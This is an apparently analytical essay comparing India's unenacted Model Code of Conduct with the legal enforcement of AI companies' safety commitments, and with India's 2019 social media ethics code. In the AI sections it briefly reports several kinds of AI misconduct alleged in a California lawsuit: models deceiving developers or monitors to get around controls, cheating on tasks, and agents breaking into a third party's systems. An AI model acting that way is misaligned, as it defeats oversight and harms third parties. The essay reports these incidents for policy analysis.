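Parliament could take control of the Model Code at any time by making it law. Since 1990, ministers and committees of MPs have proposed enacting all or part of it, and two governments have introduced bills, but none has passed into law. The Election Commission has opposed the idea since about 2001, although it might seem to have the most to gain from a statute behind its rules.

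### Goswami's eleven offences

In 1990 an all-party committee on electoral reform, led by the law minister, Dinesh Goswami, proposed putting into law only the parts of the code it thought vital. The parliamentary committee's 2013 report lists the eleven acts that Goswami's committee wanted to make electoral offences.

| Proposed offence | Compared with Part VII of the code |
|---|---|
| Combining official visits with campaigning, or using official staff for it | Same |
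| Using government vehicles or aircraft for campaigning | Same |
| Monopolising public grounds or helipads | Nearly the same |
| Monopolising government rest houses, or campaigning from them | Nearly the same |
| Advertising at public expense | No need to show that the advertisement was meant to help a party |
| Partisan coverage on official media | Covers help to any party, not only the one in power |
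| Announcing grants or paying out discretionary funds | Same |
| Laying foundation stones, inaugurating schemes, promising roads | Adds inaugurations and drops the exemption for civil servants |
| Ad hoc appointments | Covers only appointments made to help a party or candidate |
| Ministers entering polling stations without good reason | Same |
| Transferring officials on election duty during the election | Not in the code |

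Ten of the eleven items on Goswami's list come from Part VII, so the list would have filled the gap in the law almost exactly and left speeches and processions to the existing criminal law.

The small changes in wording would have mattered in court. The Commission can object to an appointment under the code because it might sway voters, but under Goswami's version a prosecutor would have had to prove that the minister made it to help a party.

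The government moved quickly at first. Lok Sabha (1990), a parliamentary paper of 25 May, includes statutory backing for important provisions of the code in a list of reforms. Five days later the government introduced a bill in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that copied the eleven offences word for word. But the government fell that November, and the bill went to a joint committee of both Houses in January 1991. Lok Sabha (1991) records that in July a former member of Goswami's committee asked a new government what it intended to do about three pending bills, including this one.

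### The 1994 bill

In February 1994 the Commission, under T. N. Seshan, stopped waiting for Parliament and gave itself the power, in paragraph 16A, to withdraw a party's recognition for breaking the code. In May an MP asked whether the Supreme Court had just confirmed the Commission's power to enforce the code. According to Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1994), H. R. Bhardwaj, a junior law minister, answered that it had not, and that the Court had merely clarified that an earlier interim order applied only until the formal notification of the election. He added that a bill to give parts of the code statutory backing was ready.

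The government withdrew the 1990 bill on 13 June 1994 and introduced a replacement in the lower house the same day. The 2013 committee's history of the attempts stops at the withdrawal, which makes it look as if the government had given up on the idea.

Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1995) records an exchange about why the replacement bill had not passed after ten months. Bhardwaj promised that it would make the code's provisions punishable and leave nothing "to imagination". Biplab Dasgupta, an MP, pointed out that it needed only a simple majority and said he could not see why the government was holding it back. Murasoli Maran, of the DMK, blamed a lack of consensus and objected to other parts of the bill. He said one clause would have made the Chief Election Commissioner consult the central government on notifications about voters' identity cards, with retrospective effect,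 and another would have let any citizen challenge a party's policies in the High Court. Bhardwaj replied that the bill followed the report of a committee on which every party sat, so he presumed the report had been unanimous, but Maran said it had not.

The bill was still pending in April 1995 and never became law. It presumably lapsed when the House was dissolved in 1996, as another 1994 bill on the Commission's budget did, according to the Election Commission of India's *Proposed Electoral Reforms* (2016).

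### The committees of 2012 and 2013

The next push came from ministers who thought the code obstructed their work. Business Standard's *Par panel for making Model Code of Conduct* (2012) reports that a note for a group of ministers on corruption suggested examining which of the Commission's instructions needed statutory form. According to the note, Pranab Mukherjee, the finance minister and head of the group, considered the code one of the biggest excuses for stalling development projects.

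In May 2012 the parliamentary standing committee on law and justice called the code's legal status "a grey area" and asked for legal remedies, referring back to Goswami's report. Jagdeep Chhokar, a co-founder of the Association for Democratic Reforms, found the committee's work careless. His *Veto vote on electoral reforms* (Chhokar 2012) pointed out that the committee had ignored six later reports on electoral reform and had confused registration, which makes a group a legal party, with recognition, which is all that paragraph 16A covers.

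In August 2013 the same standing committee went much further than Goswami. It recommended putting the provisions of the code, along with the power to withdraw recognition, into the 1951 election act or the rules under it. It also wanted the code to start only when the election was notified.

Most of the witnesses were less keen than the committee on putting the code into law. The Election Commission conceded that a statute might make the code more effective and more binding, but feared that legal battles would drag on past the election and make enforcement pointless. The top civil servant at the Department of Legal Affairs, giving a personal opinion, agreed. The committee invited six parties to a hearing that June, and only two came. Parliament has not acted on the committee's recommendation.

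### The Law Commission and the bills on simultaneous elections

The question came up again in 2025 before a joint committee of Parliament examining bills to hold national and state elections at the same time. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, told the committee that putting the code into law was "likely to be counterproductive", according to ThePrint's *Legal codification of model code will hamper its enforcement* (2025). It argued that under a statute breaches would lead to formal legal proceedings, while campaigns need decisions within days or hours. It also thought that fixed statutory wording would be poorly suited to new problems such as deepfakes, and that codifying might reduce the Election Commission's powers.

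The bills would not put the code into law. Supporters of simultaneous elections often argue that they would reduce how often the code interrupts government, which would meet Mukherjee's complaint without changing the code's rules. The joint committee has not reported yet. The Pioneer's *Lok Sabha extends One Nation One Election panel's deadline till Winter Session* (2026) gives the deadline as the start of the last week of the session, which opens on 21 December. According to Webindia123's *JPC on 'One Nation One Election' still hearing stakeholders* (2026), the committee's chairman said in early December that it still had a few states to visit and ministries to hear from. There is no sign of a separate bill in 2026 to put the code into law.

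### What a statute could add

Bhardwaj's promise of certainty looks more attractive after the Commission's recent decisions on cash payments. The Commission delayed an existing payment to farmers in Telangana in 2024 but let a new scheme in Bihar keep paying women in 2025. There may be good reasons for the difference, but with a statute, both governments would have had the same published text, and a court could have been asked to explain why that text applied differently.

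The second argument is about who makes the rules. Members of the 2013 committee complained that candidates could not keep up with all the Commission's orders. Their chairman, Shantaram Naik, said that "nobody authorised the EC to create a law", as Rediff's *Parliament panel for taking away some powers from EC* (2013) reports. Unlike MPs, commissioners cannot be voted out for writing bad rules.

A non-statutory code also carries less weight when it conflicts with an act of Parliament. The Supreme Court said in July 2026 that the code should not hold up appointments required by statute, such as those to state information commissions, according to *'Model Code Of Conduct No Bar To Statutory Appointments'* (Jain, 2026). That is probably right, since the only appointments the code bars are ad hoc ones. But it means that a minister who can point to a statutory duty to do something has a good answer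 if the Election Commission objects.

The most persuasive argument for a statute is that it lets others act when the Commission won't. The Commission has never publicly penalised a sitting prime minister under the code, but a court once unseated one under the 1951 act. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a seat in Parliament in March 1971, and her defeated opponent, Raj Narain, challenged the result. The act makes it a corrupt practice for a candidate to get certain officials to help with a campaign. In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found that Gandhi had used an officer from the prime minister's own secretariat, and state officials who had built platforms for rallies. It cancelled her election and barred her from office for six years.

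Within two weeks of the ruling against her, Gandhi's government had declared a state of emergency and begun jailing opponents. In August, Parliament changed the election law retrospectively, and in November the Supreme Court upheld the changes and restored her election. So a statute can be enforced against even the most powerful politician in the country, but that politician may also control the majority that can amend it.

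### How much speed a statute would cost

Article 329 of the Constitution stops courts from hearing a challenge to an election except through an election petition, which a candidate or voter files in the High Court after the result. The 2013 committee went too far in inferring that nobody can contest the Commission's decisions on the code in court until after the result. In 2020 the Supreme Court took only days to stay the Commission's order removing former chief minister Kamal Nath's star campaigner status. The bar also starts with the notification, so it does not cover the weeks between the announcement and the notification, when the code already applies.

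Under the 1951 act, High Courts are supposed to try to finish a petition within six months, but they often don't. The 2013 committee wrote that the usual five-year term has expired by the time a candidate gets justice, but it gave no figures, and published averages are hard to find. One famous case that gives some idea of the delay concerned Bal Thackeray, the founder of the Shiv Sena party, who asked Hindus in speeches to vote for a candidate on religious grounds.

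| Conduct | Who decided | Time to first decision | Time to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi's use of officials, 1971 election | Courts | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Thackeray's speeches, December 1987 by-election | Courts | 16 months | 8 years |
| K. Chandrashekar Rao's insults, April 2024 | Election Commission | 26 days | Same |
| Narendra Modi's Banswara speech, April 2024 | Election Commission | 31 days | Same |

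The times in the first two rows are measured from the election, and those in the other two from the speech. People remember the Gandhi and Thackeray cases because they were important and bitterly fought, so the average petition may be quicker. Even so, the courts took years in these cases, while the Commission acts within weeks.

Chhokar (2012), in *Model code and misconduct*, concluded from such delays that a statute would immediately destroy the Commission's ability to act quickly, because the Commission would have to go to court over every breach. That would be true if the statute made the courts the only enforcers, but the Commission already acts quickly on conduct that statutes cover. Appealing for votes on religious grounds has been a corrupt practice for decades. Yet within hours of a court hearing in 2019, the Commission banned Yogi Adityanath from campaigning because of his communal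 remarks.

A statute could explicitly keep that arrangement. Some members of the 2013 committee suggested something close to it that May, saying that officials should enforce the code during the campaign and that "legal recourse may follow separately". For example, an act could let the Commission issue a written order that takes effect immediately. The person affected could appeal to a panel of judges, who would have to rule within 72 hours, and the order would stand until they did.

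The number of cases looks manageable. The Commission acted on or closed about 400 party complaints in the first two months of the 2024 campaign. If one in ten had led to an appeal, the judges would have received about 40 cases in that time. Nobody has tried this with the code, though, and a party with expensive lawyers might appeal every decision. Quick rulings can also weaken the Commission, as the Nath case showed, because a stay granted in the last week of a campaign ends the penalty for good.

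To reduce delay, the committee proposed fast-track courts that would settle election disputes within twelve months. This would be a big improvement on eight years and would help to deter politicians who expect to stand again. But a verdict after a year could not protect the voters in the election where the breach happened. The existing six-month target also suggests that a deadline achieves little without more judges. The Commission seems to agree, since it asked for additional High Court judges in its 2016 proposals.

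### Who would control the text

A statute could narrow the Election Commission's power, which is a better reason to be wary of one than the speed argument, itself weaker than it first appears. The 2013 committee wanted a law "leaving no vacuum" in which the Commission could use its residuary power. Under *Mohinder Singh Gill*, the Commission's power under Article 324 operates where legislation is silent. If Parliament enacted detailed rules, a minister could argue that whatever they did not forbid was allowed, and a court might agree.

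Rediff's headline described the report as taking powers away from the Commission. Chhokar had similarly called the 2012 report another attempt at "clipping the wings" of the Commission. The proposal to start the code at notification supports this reading, because it would have given governments up to about three more weeks to announce grants after the election dates were known. Some committee members also said the Commission should act as a guide to the parties, not as an authority with absolute powers.

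Putting the code into rules under the 1951 act would probably weaken the Commission more than putting it into the act itself. The central government makes those rules after consulting the Commission, so the party in power would control the wording of its own restrictions. The Commission has asked for the power to make these rules itself. S. Y. Quraishi, then the chief election commissioner, complained to the prime minister in April 2012 that even reforms that the law ministry could make just by changing rules had long been pending.

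The critics probably overstate how deliberate this was. The 2013 committee included opposition members, and it accepted in its report that Parliament can make election law without reducing the Commission's powers. Its proposal on recognition might even have helped the Commission by giving a statutory basis to a power the Commission had assumed without one. An ordinary act also cannot repeal Article 324. But the committee did not propose any wording to protect the Commission's power, and it is hard to see why the Commission should have trusted a future government to add it.

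Good evidence supports the Law Commission's argument about flexibility. In May 2024, midway through the campaign, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In November 2026 it extended the limits on serving officials to retired ones with a single letter. The 1990 bill, by contrast, spent four years in Parliament without passing.

However, flexibility also lets an enforcer go easier on powerful people. The Commission did so in 2024, when it started sending notices about star campaigners to their party presidents. If the code had been a statute, Parliament would have had to debate that change in public.

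### Enacting only the rules on money and officials

Goswami's narrower approach avoids many of these problems. The rules on money and officials are mostly easy to check, and they rarely need updating. A minister can misuse a government car in the same way now as in 1990. The Commission could go on handling speeches under the code, because there it needs room to adapt to changes such as deepfakes, which did not exist in 1990.

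The Commission may be more open to this than its general position suggests. Its 2016 proposals include a ban on government-sponsored advertising before elections, which resembles one of Goswami's eleven offences.

Making these acts criminal offences would not be enough, though, because a conviction three years later would not undo a grant's effect on voters. The law should also restrict payments. Until the result was declared, it could forbid officials to pay out any grant that a minister had announced after the election dates were known. A finance officer could then cite the law to refuse a minister's request, and nobody would have to prove the minister's intent.

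A law would also need to start earlier to stop payments like Bihar's. The state first paid women ten days before the code began, so neither Goswami's list nor the present code would have stopped the payments. Because an assembly's term has a known end, Parliament could ban new cash schemes for the last 90 days of it. Bihar's term ended on 22 November 2025, so the ban would have started in late August, a month before the first payment. The 2013 committee, by contrast, proposed a later start. The ban would hold up some useful schemes, and it would need an exception for floods and droughts, which witnesses had already asked the committee for. It would also miss elections that a government called early.

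Even a good narrow act would leave the Commission with the cases it handles worst, those about national leaders' rally speeches. Parliament would also have to pass the act without adding clauses like the one Maran objected to in 1995. A sentence stating that nothing in the act limits the Commission's powers under Article 324 would help. It would be harder to find a government willing to propose limits on itself. The government that did so in 1990 lost power less than six months after introducing its bill.

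## Turning AI companies' promises into legal duties

India has debated since 1990 whether to put the Model Code into law. California vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and enacted another a year later. It moved quickly partly because the new statute leaves the companies to write most of the safety rules themselves. The state can then fine them for breaking those rules.

The EU instead lets a company sign a code as evidence that it is complying with a statute. American states can also use older laws against deception when a company breaks a public promise.

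### A duty to follow a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights.

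The act doesn't set a minimum for any of these. If a company promises in its framework that an outside team will test every new model, skipping a test breaks the law, but the act doesn't require those tests without such a promise. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

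A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily when it dropped its pause commitment. Because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for SB 53, the law may not cover a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A prosecutor could argue that both documents count, because the law defines a framework by its content, not its title.

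New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline and stricter penalties. Companies will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general will bring lawsuits under the act, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies and can read every framework before anyone complains.

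*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and carry out safety frameworks. Enforcement is far behind. California doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been an obvious first case, but it has produced no public ruling.

The state laws also define critical safety incidents narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a privacy think tank, notes that they require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while a June 2026 federal draft did not. California's definition does cover one kind of event without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that escapes a test and copies another company's data may still fall outside the reporting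 rule.

### Signing a code to show compliance

In the EU, the AI Act itself sets the duties. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

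The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework, sends it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and gives the office a report on each model before release. It must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and of a death within ten. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can use the code to show that it meets the act's requirements.

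About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

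Although Meta refused to sign the EU code, it must still meet the statute's duties and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute could miss the deadline in the Seoul commitments without consequence, whereas a company that rejects the EU code gives up only the easiest way to prove compliance. India's parties are in a similar position under the Model Code.

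Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine yet. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

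The act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering it to act. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding by a formal decision. The company still writes the promise but can no longer change it when keeping it becomes expensive.

The code shares some weaknesses with the companies' own frameworks. Each signatory still decides, within limits, what level of risk is acceptable, and many measures depend on words like "appropriate". Under the code, however, a public body can reject a company's interpretation and test the model to check it.

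### Suing over the promise itself

California already had a statute on frontier AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state used older laws to sue over the breach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit against two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

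The first ground is the one that bears on voluntary commitments. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because the company was building models that cheated on tasks, tried to deceive their monitors and attacked third parties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state has to show that OpenAI's public statements were likely to mislead people, but not that the company owed anyone a safety framework.

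The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. This doesn't prove deception, because a company that publishes its most serious incidents has not necessarily misled anyone about the rest. Much will depend on what OpenAI led people to expect.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of unusual carelessness, but a weaker one against a charge of deception, which depends on the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it told people.

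Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each undisclosed incident counted once, 53 incidents and two defendants would come to $265,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement, a million people would come to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Both figures are illustrative, and judges have wide discretion over the count.

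Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is easy to check whether a company kept a promise to test every model for a named danger, but almost impossible to prove in court that it broke a vague one. Anthropic's description of its new safety goals as "not hard commitments" would probably help it in a deception case. If a state relies only on deception law, companies may lie less but also commit to less in their safety frameworks.

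Negligence law depends less on how a promise is worded. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue without proving that they read the company's safety framework. They must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The framework can still be useful evidence, because it shows which precautions the company thought sensible. But American courts do not usually treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, since that would punish companies for setting strict ones. Negligence also requires an injury, so it does little about a missed test that caused no harm.

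### Approval without a statute

The US government has been reviewing AI models before release, although no statute requires it. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary review. OpenAI launched one set of models as a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as effectively government approval.

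This is probably the closest American parallel to the Model Code, since a powerful company gave up something it wanted at the request of a body that had no statute behind it. But Indian parties can read the code and know which day it starts, while the American reviews have no comparable public text. In August 2026 a group of senators asked for one and argued that a rigorous and predictable process ultimately needs a statute (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

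The White House has since gone further. Its superintelligence task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three serious proposals would replace this arrangement with a federal law. A fourth text is the draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers.

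The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to check the companies, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. The official would also have 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The bill set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

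Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

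The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 2 December. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current texts. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even the companies' own staff could use them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs presented the proposal as a way to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

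Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been advocating since June.

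| | Who checks the models | How fast the government could stop one | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Commerce could block a model, but the July version allowed 180 days to write each main set of rules | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | At once, since a model could not be released without approval | Stronger ones survive |
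| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Emergency orders almost as soon as the act passed, most other measures after 18 months | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours, then Commerce has to persuade a federal court | Mostly overridden, though Anthropic has promised to revise the wording |

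None of these is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so Congress has a month left to pass the MONITOR Act. After that, Schiff would have to introduce it again. India's 1994 bill on the Model Code probably lapsed in the same way.

### Do the Indian objections apply?

India's Election Commission opposes turning the Model Code of Conduct into a statute mainly because it fears slower decisions. That concern applies less to AI companies' promises, because no public body oversees most of them now. The exception is the informal review of releases by federal officials, which a legal process could slow.

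Under MONITOR a slow decision mainly hurts the developer, which cannot sell its model while it waits, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would hurt the public, because the model would stay available while Commerce argued its case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft would not also require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

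A reasonable argument for the court is that an administration could use a power to block models against a company it disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry after the Defense Department moved to cut it off in early 2026, and Hashim thinks this explains the draft. But Commerce could issue a written, reasoned order that took effect immediately, and a court could then review it within days.

The Law Commission's objection that a statute would freeze the wording applies to some of these texts much more than others. SB 53 fixes its computing and revenue thresholds in the act, so only the legislature can change them, although a state department must recommend updates every year. The European Commission can adjust the EU's computing threshold without a new act, and the code can be revised separately. The SAFE draft leaves safety standards to CAISI. Anthropic's draft has the most serious problem,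 because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the states could not do so instead. That is hard to defend when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Hashim cites, thinks AI systems may be fully able to improve themselves next year.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. India avoids this problem because parties cannot choose who enforces the Model Code against them. Still, Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

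Indian critics also feared that Parliament would take power from the Election Commission while appearing to support it. The American equivalent is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, and in that case the fear has been justified. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but net-negative as written because it would have overridden state AI laws so broadly. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption but, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Anthropic's draft went further in one respect, as it would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It isn't clear how much of California's suit could continue under such a rule, since Bonta is asking a state court to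 change how OpenAI develops its models.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules instead of fifty. That argument will get stronger if state laws diverge, but SB 53 and RAISE define the main risks in much the same way, so the burden is still modest. By December, all three congressional proposals left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Congress can therefore create a federal enforcer and let California keep its own.

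### One breach under two laws

Suppose a company's framework promises that filters will block requests for help attacking computer networks. On day 0 the company discovers that the filters have been off for one group of customers for three weeks. It switches them back on, and nobody appears to have been hurt. The company sells the model in California and the EU and has signed the EU code.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. California served a subpoena 71 days later, on 30 September, and sued 47 days after that. The illustrative timeline below uses these intervals in both places, although the AI Office may be faster or slower. The other dates are assumptions.

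| Step | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Company discovers the fault | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Enforcer learns of it | Day 30, from an employee | Day 20, from the company's updated report on the model |
| Formal demand for evidence | Day 101 | Day 91 |
| Case against the company | Day 148, lawsuit | Day 138, preliminary findings |
| First binding order on safety | Day 208, a judge's interim order | Day 183, a decision by the Commission |

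The fault would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company would not have to report it, and the attorney general would depend on an insider coming forward. The EU code, by contrast, requires a signatory to update its report when something has materially undermined its case that the model is safe.

California's SB 53 provides for a fine but not an order to fix the problem. To get an order, the attorney general would have to add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge. In the EU, the Commission makes that decision itself. The company can challenge the decision in court, but it normally applies in the meantime.

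Both laws are much slower than the Election Commission, which took about a month to act on the 2024 speeches by Rao and Modi. A judge in California can act within days if a danger is immediate, and the emergency power in the SAFE draft is meant for such cases, but neither would help much here because the filters are working again. By day 183 or 208, an order would do little except require the company to prove that the filters stay on, and the possible fine would matter more.

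In both columns, most of the delay comes before anyone decides anything. An embedded assessor with a duty to report breaches to the enforcer could cut the first wait to a few days. Access to the company's records might remove much of the second wait, since the enforcer would not have to request them first. METR's staff at Anthropic already have similar access, but no statute requires them to report a breach to California or the AI Office.

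## What happened when technology companies signed election codes

The Californian and EU laws are too new to show how technology companies behave when somebody tries to enforce their promises. India has a longer record, because in 2019 the Election Commission asked social media companies for a code like the one it applies to parties. That code is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the Indian approach works on technology companies.

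The election codes are an imperfect test of AI companies' safety commitments. The technology companies promised to deal with other people's unlawful posts, which is a small sacrifice, whereas pausing a model would be a large one for an AI company. But if a promise that required little sacrifice proved hard to enforce, one that requires more is likely to be harder.

### A code written overnight

On 19 March 2019, nine days after the Model Code came into force for the general election, the Election Commission of India met representatives of Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat and TikTok, along with their trade association, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI). The Commission recalls in its history, *Leap of Faith*, that it proposed self-regulation along the lines of the Model Code, which it said had "worked well without any statutory backing". The second edition keeps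 the comparison but drops the claim that the Model Code had worked well, though an editor may simply have cut it.

The technology companies promised a draft within 24 hours, according to Firstpost's *Will draft code of ethics within 24 hours to avoid misuse* (2019), and presented the Voluntary Code of Ethics the next day. Chief Election Commissioner Sunil Arora welcomed it as a good beginning but "a work in making", according to Country and Politics' *Social Media Platforms present "Voluntary Code of Ethics* (2019).

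The companies could write the code so quickly because most of the bargaining was over. During 2018 a committee under Umesh Sinha, a senior Commission official, had studied the "silence period", the 48 hours before polling closes, when Section 126 of the 1951 election act bans campaigning at public meetings and on television. The committee asked Facebook whether it could block election advertisements in those hours. Facebook's representative said the company would consider it and suggested consulting IAMAI, whose president sent a letter proposing that the Commission report individual posts to the platforms instead. Sabrang India's *Election Commission Failed to Curb Fake News Online* traces the code to that letter. The companies then softened several of the committee's proposals further.

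| Subject | What the committee proposed | What the companies signed |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertisements in the silence period | An early draft would have kept them off the platforms | Act on reports from the Commission |
| Advertisements without the Commission's certificate | Platforms should not carry them | Let advertisers submit certificates, and act on uncertified advertisements that the Commission reports |
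| Archive of political advertisements | Publish sponsor, spending and reach | Use existing labels and disclosure tools |
| Reports to the Commission | Send a report on measures against abuse | Send an update if the Commission makes a valid request through IAMAI |
| Oversight | IAMAI may set up a committee to study platforms' conduct | IAMAI coordinates with its members |

Facebook had wanted this outcome. Market.us Scoop's *How Facebook lobbied the Election Commission ahead of the 2019 elections*, a repost of a MediaNama article, quotes at length from an internal memo of May 2019 that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked. "Avoiding fresh legal obligation was our priority", the memo's writers explained, and they said the company had managed it with minimal changes to its processes. They also credited the code with preventing a court order. A lawyer had asked the Bombay High Court to have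 paid political content banned from the platforms in the silence period. On 15 March the Commission told the judges that it would issue directions on the subject. Two weeks later it asked them to treat its press note about the companies' code as its decision, and the judges accepted the companies' commitments.

A Commission spokesperson disputed Facebook's account, pointing out that Section 126 already banned political advertising on social media during the silence period. Another official told The Intersection, for *How Facebook jumped without a hoop*, that the Commission accepted a voluntary code as a compromise because amending the law would have taken too long. Lack of time was a good reason to accept a weak text three weeks before voting began, but a poor reason to keep it afterwards. In September 2019, the Commission and IAMAI extended the same text to all future elections.

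### What the companies promised

The Press Information Bureau's *Voluntary Code of Ethics* (2019) reproduces the code's eight clauses. Two commit companies only to "endeavour" to do something. Only one of the eight sets a deadline, with platforms committing to have reports of silence-period breaches "acknowledged and/or processed within 3 hours". A platform that confirmed receipt within three hours but removed the post two days later could therefore claim to have kept its promise. Other requests need only "expeditious" action.

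The Election Commission of India has described the code as stronger than it is. In its press note announcing the extension, *"Voluntary Code of Ethics" by Social Media Platforms* (2019), it wrote that platforms "will ensure" that all political advertisements have certificates, and it repeated this in training slides for election officials in 2024. Officials who learned the code from the slides would expect the platforms to find uncertified advertisements themselves, which the platforms never promised to do.

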